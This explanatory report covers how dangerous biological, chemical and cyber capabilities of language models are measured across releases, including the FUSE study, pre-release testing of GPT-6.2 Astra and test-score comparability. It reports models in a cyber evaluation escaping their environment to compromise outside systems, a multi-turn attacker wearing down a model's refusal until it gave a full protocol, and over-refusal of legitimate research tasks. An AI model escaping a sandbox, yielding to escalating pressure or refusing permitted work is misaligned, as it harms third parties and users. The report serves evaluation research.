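# Measuring hazardous capabilities across successive language model releases, and the timing of safeguards

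## Dangerous-capability tests and the release cycle

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. In a typical test, testers describe a virology experiment that has gone wrong, ask the model for the cause, and score its answers against those of working virologists. Developers of large language models run such tests before major releases, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Most of the effort goes to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, though several developers also test whether models can automate AI research or escape human control.

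Testers look for hazardous knowledge, which is information or practical know-how that brings a person closer to causing mass harm, whether a model only holds it or also supplies it. An example is the lab experience that lets a virologist work out why a culture keeps dying. Developers try to keep such knowledge from users with safeguards at two levels. A model-level safeguard is a refusal that the developer trains into the model, such as declining to help someone get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier's checks. A system-level safeguard operates outside the model, such as a separate classifier that reads the exchange and stops the answer before the user sees it.

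An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. The company Reflection introduced one such model, Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse and for loss of control, along with an independent cyber evaluation by the firm Irregular. For an open-weight model, the tests before release matter most, because filters on the company's servers don't affect copies on other people's machines, and nobody can recall those copies.

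A raw score means little without a comparison, such as an expert baseline or a capability threshold. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same test. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes how the company measured successive versions of its Claude models against world-class virologists. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold counts all the help that models have added since 2021, whereas a test that compares each new model only with what its users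 already have can miss a large increase made in small steps.

### Where the tests came from

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the skills they would need to copy themselves and fund their own operation. OpenAI and its outside testers tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described these efforts and proposed making such tests a routine part of building a model. They distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous, however well it behaves, if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. They wanted developers to test models before, during and after training, and again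 after deployment. They also wanted the tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see models approaching a danger point before they passed it.

Google DeepMind piloted dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.0. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on that model, describes tests of offensive cyber skill, persuasion, self-proliferation and situational awareness (whether a model can reason about and alter the systems it runs on). In the cyber tests, staff gave the models a command line and a set of hacking puzzles. The stronger versions solved various entry-level puzzles, but all the versions struggled with puzzles that required longer exploration and planning.

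Most early tests were private, so outside researchers had few they could use. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set in circulation seems to be smaller, since a later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) counts 3,668 questions.

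Developers meanwhile began to tie test results to decisions about safeguards and release. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds. A result above a threshold commits the company to stronger safeguards and, in most cases, to holding back the model until they are ready. Companies write and revise these policies themselves, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

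### The kinds of test

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest test and the easiest to repeat, because a program can mark the answers. WMDP leaves out the most dangerous facts and covers their precursors, neighbours and components instead. Its scores are therefore an indirect measure of dangerous capability, since they reflect knowledge rather than action and don't directly test the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues concluded that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

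A low score on a dangerous-capability test shows that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if nothing suppressed its answers. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* reports a case in which instructions lowered the score. SciGuard, a system that runs on GPT-4, had instructions to pick an answer at random whenever a question looked hazardous. It scored 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4 alone, although the underlying model's knowledge of chemistry was unchanged.

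Multiple-choice sets are more useful for ranking models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that CWM, a coding model, scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, while three comparable open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. This is fair evidence that CWM adds little of this particular knowledge to what people can already download, but not that 78.1% is a safe score.

In open-ended troubleshooting tests, testers describe a procedure that failed, and the model must work out why without a list of options to choose from. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, concentrates on errors that scientists meet in real laboratory work, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared the tests of eight developers. Such tests come closer to measuring the know-how that novices lack, so if a model stays well below the expert baseline, its developer can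 argue that a real obstacle remains. That argument depends on how well the baseline was measured. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists factors that can shift a baseline, such as whether the human experts could look things up, how long they had, and what incentives they had to do well. Even a correct diagnosis on paper doesn't show whether a beginner could act on it.

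Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act over many steps. The standard form in cyber security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a flaw in deliberately vulnerable software. A cyber range simulates a whole network. Anthropic and experts from Carnegie Mellon University tested Claude on ranges of about 50 machines. Claude could not succeed alone, but with Incalmo, a set of tools written by security researchers, it reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Success on a realistic range is strong evidence that a model can break into real networks, because the tasks are similar. Capture-the-flag challenges provide less evidence because they are short and leave out most of a real operation. When a model fails a test, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability, since it may succeed with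 the next set of tools.

Agent tasks can also cause harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with the incident. Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing among the hazards of model evaluation in 2023.

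Expert red-teaming can catch problems that the writers of fixed questions did not think of. Specialists play the attacker, follow up on answers, try different approaches, and judge whether the resulting plan would work. In early 2025, Anthropic's specialists reached mixed conclusions about Claude. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others found too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Such judgements are hard to compare across releases because the next model may face different experts with different ideas about what to try.

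Trials with human participants come closest to measuring how much a model helps people with hazardous tasks. Researchers give one group a model and another group only conventional resources such as the internet, set both the same task, and call the difference in results uplift. CSIS cites two such trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Both results can be right, because the first trial tested writing a protocol and the second tested carrying out laboratory work.

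Trials can overstate or understate risk. When organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, they remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. A trial that finds no effect may simply have had too few participants to detect one. Trials are also slow and expensive, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of for every model.

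### One release from start to finish

The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, are on record because SecureBio, an outside tester, published them in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during or after training. Testers need versions of it with and without safeguards to measure both what the model can do and what a user would get. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested versions of one checkpoint that differed only in their safeguards: one had its biological classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full set that public users would encounter.

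Developers usually begin internal testing by comparing the new model with older ones on automated question sets, which takes days. If the new model does clearly better than any they have already judged acceptable, they test whether it removes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The Forum says this takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. If no obstacle seems to remain, they can simulate a large part of an attack. Much of the testing stays inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observed in November 2026.

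Outside testers come next or work in parallel. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. Its main finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA-order screening. Earlier models had refused such requests more often in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Other outside groups test for different risks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes an external group's tests for deception, scheming and sabotage.

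After testing, someone has to decide which thresholds the model has reached and whether its safeguards are adequate. Developers often keep this decision separate from the testing team so that testers don't feel pressure to meet a launch date. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber security and its "High" level for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi.

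The developer publishes the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of release, so outsiders could check its reasoning only once the model was in use. It separates the tests that bear on a threshold from those it lists as informational, and also covers threat modelling and safeguards. SecureBio published its own summary later, on 2 December.

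Testing can continue after release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring their models and retest them after any update that could raise the risk. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also still tighten a filter or withdraw access. Not every developer goes through the whole cycle. The Future of Life Institute found detailed biological and cyber tests for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no mention of either kind for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

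### What carries over to the next model

The sequence of steps, the areas of risk and a core of older tests repeat from one release to the next. The Institute's list for GPT-5, a 2025 model, includes TroubleshootingBench, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols, and a virology troubleshooting set. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published in October 2026 for a life-sciences model, includes all three, plus four tasks on proteins, viruses and phages that are not on the GPT-5 list.

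Most releases come with new tests. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identified several he had not seen before. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. No model can have seen the answers in training, but that advantage lasts only until the academics publish. Prompts, tools, computing budgets and safeguards also change between releases. Developers can also run the same test differently. For example, xAI ran SecureBio's virology questions on Grok 4 without the images.

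Successive system cards include some of the same tests. A reader comparing two cards needs to determine whether capability has changed or only the way it was measured. The reader also needs to know whether access has changed, so that a given user can obtain more than before despite refusals and filters. The third question is whether there is still time to act before the same ability appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

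## What a model knows, what it refuses and what a user can obtain

People use "dangerous capability" for four things. Latent ability is the most a model could do if testers found the best way to bring it out, and nobody can observe it directly. Ability under a given elicitation is what testers observe when they use a particular set of prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. Accessible assistance is the hazardous help a particular user can obtain from the system as its developer offers it, with refusals and filters in place. Real-world risk is the likelihood and scale of harm, which also depends on who is asking, what they intend, and whether they have the materials and skill to act on an answer.

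Suppose a developer releases two models and testers put the same 100 hazardous questions to both. The older model can answer 60 correctly and refuses none, so a user gets 60 correct answers. The newer model could answer 80, but it refuses half of the questions, including half of those it could answer, so a user gets 40. Testers who had the safeguards switched off would report that latent ability rose by a third, from 60 to 80, while testers who used the public versions would report that accessible assistance fell by a third, from 60 to 40. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how real-world risk had changed. The relevant number is 80 if a determined attacker can get past the refusals or steals the model's parameters, and closer to 40 if not. Either way, the answers matter only if the attacker couldn't easily find them elsewhere.

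In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 84.4% on WMDP's biology questions and refused 12.8% of a separate set of prompts about biological hazards. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 86.3% and refused 50.4%. Accuracy rose slightly, while the refusal rate nearly quadrupled. But both models are open-weight, so someone who wants to remove their refusals can do so. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that further training of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models greatly reduced refusals and left their accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions intact.

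The help a user can get from a model can also change without a new release. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% of the hazard prompts when it reasoned before answering and 67.9% when it didn't, though its accuracy on the biology questions differed by less than one point. Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse more biology prompts within a three-month period by adding refusals outside the model, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

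### The FUSE study

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge, resistance to pressure and the usefulness of harmful answers in the same 12 commercial models. The models came from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi) and were released between March 2023 and August 2026. The main study covers biology and chemistry. The researchers used the ordinary commercial interfaces, so they tested each model with its safeguards on.

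Every model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions that tested its knowledge. The researchers published each model's plain accuracy and an ability score calculated with item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each question is.

The defence test has 298 scenarios of five rounds each. An automated attacker made a request and then pressed harder, choosing each new message according to whether the model had refused, partly helped or fully helped. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the whole conversation and scored the strength of the model's defence out of 100. In one scenario DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in a single short sentence but had supplied a complete technical protocol by the fifth round, so a test that stopped after one question would have recorded a refusal.

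For harm, they asked 200 open-ended questions and sorted the replies into written refusals, empty replies and answers. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers alone, from 0 to 100, on how complete, practical, easy to resource and novel they were. This gives two numbers for each model: RR, the share of questions that got no answer, and H, the average severity of the answers it did give. Their product is the expected harm per question:

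EH = (1 − RR) × H

Claude Opus 4.8 left 18% of the questions unanswered, and its answers averaged 77.96, so its expected harm is 0.82 × 77.96 = 63.93. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question, with an average of 69.60, so its expected harm is 69.60. By this measure, the 2026 model is safer than the 2023 one. However, only 1% of Claude's replies were written refusals, and the other 17% were empty. If only written refusals count as safe and empty replies are scored as average answers, Claude's expected harm becomes 0.99 × 77.96 = 77.18. That moves it from the third-lowest expected harm of the twelve models to the highest.

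The table lists the main results that Jin and colleagues published, in order of model release. The two knowledge columns show accuracy on all questions and on the 304 about specific hazards.

| Model | Released | Knowledge, all (%) | Knowledge, hazard-specific (%) | Defence | RR (%) | H | EH, empty replies safe | EH, only written refusals safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mar 2023 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 69.60 | 69.60 | 69.60 |
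| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 67.5 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 69.33 | 67.25 | 67.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 0.5 | 69.55 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 60.2 | 1.0 | 74.31 | 73.57 | 73.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 89.9 | 14.0 | 73.88 | 63.54 | 73.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 99.6 | 23.0 | 75.67 | 58.27 | 73.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 94.4 | 11.0 | 75.24 | 66.96 | 66.96 |
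| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 96.3 | 12.0 | 72.80 | 64.06 | 66.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 0.5 | 76.08 | 75.69 | 75.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 99.6 | 18.0 | 77.96 | 63.93 | 77.18 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 95.8 | 4.5 | 70.92 | 67.73 | 67.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Aug 2026 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 10.5 | 77.07 | 68.98 | 75.15 |

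Jin and colleagues concluded that no stage improved uniformly. Knowledge rose within each family, defence diverged between families, and answers did not become less severe. This is fair for the three stages together, but it understates the change in defence. In every family with more than one release, each new model scored at least as high on defence as the one before it. The gains varied by family, with GPT rising from 65.3 to 96.3 and DeepSeek only from 60.2 to 73.3.

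A model's knowledge is a poor guide to its defence score. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same accuracy, but their defence scores are 29.7 points apart. A small cyber security pilot with three older models gave a similar result. All three answered at least 98.7% of the knowledge questions correctly, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

### How far the FUSE results hold

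The evidence that knowledge rose in every model family is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for science in general. Most of the 3,773 questions cover background science that an attacker would need but any student also learns. Restricting the test to the 304 hazard-specific questions hardly changes the overall ranking, but it changes the recent trend. On those questions, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.8 scored 73.7%, 74.0% and 73.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5.4. With so few questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a small gain could have gone undetected. DeepSeek, however, improved from 72.0% to 79.3%.

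Mixing model sizes also exaggerates some of the trends. The Claude series starts with Haiku 3, a small model, and continues with three versions of Opus, Anthropic's large model. Overall accuracy rises by 9.5 points from Haiku 3 to Opus 4, but by only 1.5 points across the three Opus models. DeepSeek's series likewise goes from a Flash model to a Pro model within the same generation.

On the knowledge test, the researchers marked empty replies as wrong, so a question blocked by a filter counts the same as one the model couldn't answer. This might explain why Claude's biology accuracy fell from 84.7% with Opus 4.5 to 78.4% with Opus 4.8, a drop that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Its chemistry accuracy had also fallen, from 75.7% with Opus 4 to 71.2% with Opus 4.5, which they don't mention. Anthropic may have changed the model's knowledge, or a filter may have blocked more of the questions,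 and the published accuracies aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

On the defence test, by contrast, an empty reply earns nearly full marks. The three Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns. If the conversations in which Opus 4.8 returned nothing at all count as zero, its score drops from 99.6 to 23.7. Scoring them as zero is deliberately harsh, but the size of the drop shows that the test can establish little about the model behind the filter. If entirely empty conversations are left out instead, Opus 4 scores 72.8, below the older Haiku 3, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 29.7 points to 12.6.

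Jin and colleagues plausibly attribute the empty replies to a filter, because they arrived without an error message. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's refusals on biology prompts come more from the access path than from the model, since 99.8% of them fell under the same reason code. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used a more direct check in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, detecting Anthropic's blocks from a machine-readable refusal code in the reply. Testers who record that code can tell a block from a technical fault.

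Even when a filter is confirmed to have blocked a reply, evaluators must choose how to score the empty result. An empty reply doesn't help someone using the commercial interface, so 63.93 is the better estimate of what that user can obtain from Claude Opus 4.8. The figure of 77.18 is a rough guess at what the user would get without the filter. It could be too high, because the model might have refused anyway, or too low, because the filter may block the worst requests. Anyone comparing two releases should score empty replies the same way for each, and preferably report results under both scoring methods.

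The harm questions are a bigger problem. Of the 200, 150 come from test sets on laboratory safety and laboratory protocols, and many of the protocol questions are near-duplicates. A model should give complete, practical answers to ordinary laboratory questions, so some of the rise in H may reflect better help with normal science, and a higher RR may partly reflect refusals of harmless requests.

Other tests show that this is common. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Most of the 16 combinations of model and agent software refused the legitimate tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models on prompts that differed only in their biological risk. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the risky prompts while answering the harmless ones, but it ranked seventh by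 overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did 65% worse than earlier versions on the same measure and was no better at catching risky prompts. So a higher refusal rate in a new release doesn't by itself mean that dangerous help has become harder to get.

Counting refusals can also miss partial help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models hedged and then helped on the riskiest prompts. FUSE counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a standard refusal phrase, even if useful text followed.

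Finally, the automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives much higher scores than human experts do. Three experts scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harm answers, and agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o-mini scored the same items 23.8 points higher on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm, so it overstated both how well models resisted and how dangerous their answers were. The error was largest for conversations the experts considered unsafe, which makes weak defenders look better than they should. The judge ranked items in roughly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm (1 would be perfect agreement). Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores only to compare models.

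Some of those comparisons are also shaky. GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings were 7.9 points above the average of five other judges for answers from GPT models, but only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it for answers from other families. Subtracting these differences would put GPT-3.5-Turbo at about 61.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 62 to 63, even with empty replies counted as safe. This correction is crude because the bias may differ between GPT models, but it removes Claude's apparent advantage. Under the other convention, Claude's answers still score well above GPT-3.5-Turbo's for severity.

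An expected harm of 64 means that the answer to an average question scores 64 points on a rubric. None of these numbers is a probability of harm, and a real attacker's questions aren't average. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly equal expected harm, at 69.60 and 68.98. GPT-3.5-Turbo always answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers less often but with more severe content, so an attacker who can ask again would probably prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

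### Scores that leave out refusals

Testers who want to measure a model's ability separately from its refusals sometimes use a refusal-corrected score, which is the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 80 right, its raw score is 56% and its corrected score is 56 ÷ 80 = 70%.

The correction assumes that the model would have done as well on the 20 questions it refused as on those it answered. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if it would have got all 20 wrong, to 76%, if it would have got all 20 right. Readers can work out this range if the tester publishes the number of refusals.

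The assumption often fails. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) shows mathematically that, for factual questions, a model's remaining answers look better the more its refusals fall on questions it would get wrong. With hazardous questions, refusals presumably depend more on how dangerous the topic is than on what the model doesn't know. But dangerous questions can also be harder. In FUSE, 11 of the 12 models did worse on the hazard-specific questions than on the full set. If a new release refused those questions and the old one answered them, the new release's corrected score would rise with no gain in ability. Comparing the two releases only on questions that both answered avoids this problem, but it excludes the hazard-specific questions, which matter most.

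FUSE's severity score H has the same weakness, because it averages only over answers. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe to accept, they likewise left blocked runs out of the pass rate. So many runs were blocked that they called the results preliminary.

A model's score cannot be corrected for refusals if the model refused every attempt. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one of the three biology tasks. Their raw scores on that task don't measure ability, and correcting them would require dividing by zero.

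Multiple-choice questions largely keep refusals from hiding what a model knows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models answer options for questions the models had refused in open form. The models answered these correctly about as often as other questions. Multiple-choice scores therefore mainly measure knowledge and provide little information about safeguards.

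### Testing with and without safeguards

A better solution is to test each model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies should report both results, because they measure different things. Tests without safeguards show roughly what an attacker could get by stealing the model, retraining it or breaking through its defences. Tests with safeguards show whether those defences work against users of the public service.

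What a developer should do depends on how dangerous the unprotected model is and how reliably the protected model refuses. If the unprotected model lacks dangerous abilities, weak refusals may be acceptable for now, but the developer should fix them before building a stronger model. If the unprotected model is dangerous and the refusals are reliable, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled service while keeping its parameters secret. If it is dangerous and the refusals are weak, the developer should not deploy it in any form until the safeguards improve.

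Bowen and colleagues compared knowledge and refusals in four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on chemistry questions from WMDP. When the researchers sent them 39 dangerous chemistry requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10% to 15%. A policymaker who considered that level of knowledge dangerous would want better refusals for GPT-4o and better protection against theft for o1. The comparison is only an illustration, because the researchers had no unprotected versions and had to measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which models rarely refuse.

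Bowen and colleagues argued for testing a model's refusals even when its inability to do anything dangerous is a sufficient argument for safety, because the next model may be more capable and the developer will want to know beforehand whether its methods work. Their case is even stronger for anyone following a series of releases, because a fall in the public version's score could mean that the model knows less or that it refuses more. Two scores per release separate these explanations, provided that the test stays the same.

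A more practical objection is that the unprotected version is dangerous. Developers often train refusals in alongside everything else, so they may have to build a version without refusals just for the tests, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues accepted this risk and responded with strict security and limited access, including confidential reporting to governments. That seems reasonable for a company that already holds the parameters, but less so if its security is poor.

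The label "without safeguards" also needs checking. Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports and found that Meta described some cyber tests as having no guardrails although the models still refused requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions without specifying how often they refused. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, while OpenAI reported both kinds for o1. Practice has since changed, and SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biological safeguards is close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted.

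Even two scores don't measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them, so Bowen and colleagues asked for separate tests of robustness. A plain refusal test shows only how a model responds to direct requests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. In another assessment, SecureBio found that unreleased OpenAI models regularly steered risky questions towards safer answers. It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around this, and it still considered the models' potential to help experts plan an attack a critical concern.

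## When scores from different dates can be compared

Suppose a model scores 60% on a virology test in January and its successor scores 70% in September. The ten-point gap measures a difference between the two models only if the testers used the same questions, grading, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and treated refusals the same way.

Differences in how attempts are counted can produce a large gap between scores. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972. If one system card reports the average over ten tries and the next counts any success in ten, the score rises from 30% to 97% even though the model hasn't changed.

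Refusals also make scores harder to compare. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than the new model on two biology tests, excluding refused questions. But those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they know more.

Sometimes the dates are also slightly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots models by their original release dates, but for some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version. Those early scores may be too high, which would make progress look slower than it was.

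### Ability and difficulty

Testers can't keep the same questions for ever, because questions leak or become too easy. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, lets them change the questions and still compare results. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, and puts both on one scale. Jin and colleagues used this version for the knowledge test in FUSE:

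P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a model answers a given question correctly. The model's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is b. The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a model with no relevant knowledge picks the right answer, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

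If a model's ability is far below a question's difficulty, the model is guessing and P(correct) is close to c. If its ability is far above the difficulty, P(correct) is close to 1. If the two are equal, P(correct) is halfway between c and 1.

On a test whose questions all have difficulty 0, an older model with θ = 0 would have an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75 / 2, or 62.5%. A better model with θ = 1 would score 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 79.8%. The developer might then replace the test with a harder version whose questions all have difficulty 1.

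| | Old version (b = 0) | New version (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (θ = 0) | 62.5% | 45.2% |
| Better model (θ = 1) | 79.8% | 62.5% |

If the developer changed versions between the two releases, it would publish 62.5% both times. A reader comparing the two system cards would conclude that nothing had improved.

Testers don't know θ or b in advance, so they estimate them from the answers. Jin and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty from the share p of their 12 models that answered it correctly. For a four-option question, the difficulty is ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)). A question that 62.5% of the models answer correctly has difficulty 0, and one that 40% answer correctly has difficulty 1.39.

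A stronger group of models would get the same question right more often, so the question would receive a lower difficulty rating. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing ability scores from different versions of their question bank. Within a single version, ranking the models by ability or by plain accuracy gave the same order in chemistry and nearly the same order in biology.

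Other versions of the theory add a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that this could reduce the influence of mislabelled questions, which tend to separate models poorly. These versions still assume that a model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes that assumption by adding a term for how well a particular model suits a particular question.

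### Anchor items

Anchor items are questions that testers keep unchanged between versions of a test. Suppose the new version in the example above includes 200 of the old questions. The better model gets 79.8% of these right, which puts it at θ = 1 on the old scale and shows the progress that the raw scores hid. It gets 62.5% of the new questions right, so their difficulty must also be 1.

More generally, when testers calibrate two versions separately, each version has its own zero and unit. To link them, testers choose A and B in the equation θ(old scale) = A × θ(new scale) + B so that the anchors behave as similarly as possible in both. If the testers had set the difficulty of the new questions to zero, the anchors would give A = 1 and B = 1.

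Linking can work very well with enough data. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) linked four quarterly calibrations of the Duolingo English Test. The resulting question difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. However, each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, whereas FUSE had 12 models. Jin and colleagues plan to keep anchors when they change their questions, but have so far checked the method only on synthetic data.

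Leaked anchors can be worse than no anchors. Suppose half of the 200 old questions have leaked into the training data of a model whose real ability is still 0. It gets every leaked question right and 62.5% of the others, for an average of 81.25%. The formula converts this to an ability of 1.1, slightly higher than that of the model that really gained a full unit. If testers used this model to link the two versions, they would also overestimate the difficulty of the new questions by 1.1, and later models would get too much credit for answering them.

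An anchor's difficulty can also drift without a leak. A question about a new laboratory technique becomes easier once textbooks cover it, even for models that are no better at the rest of biology. Jewsbury and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect every anchor to stay equally difficult, so they require only that the anchors stay stable as a group. They fit a provisional link, remove the 10% of anchors that deviate most from it, and fit again, up to five times.

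*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) takes a related approach to translated tests. It uses the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors, then checks which of the other questions have become easier or harder. Testers could use the same method to compare dates instead of languages.

Both approaches identify questions that have changed relative to the rest. If most of the anchors leaked at once, the ones that had not leaked would look like the outliers, and testers might remove them and mistake the leak for progress. So testers also need evidence, independent of the scores, that the anchors have stayed private.

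### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. By the formula, going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the score on questions of difficulty 0 by 17 points. An equal gain in ability, from θ = 4 to θ = 5, raises it only from 98.7% to 99.5%, and a few errors in the answer key would hide that difference. Very hard tests don't separate weak models, which all score close to the guessing rate.

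Test designers can spread out the difficulty of the questions so that a test stays useful for longer. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that, with a fixed number of questions, this leaves fewer near any given level of ability, so the results there are noisier.

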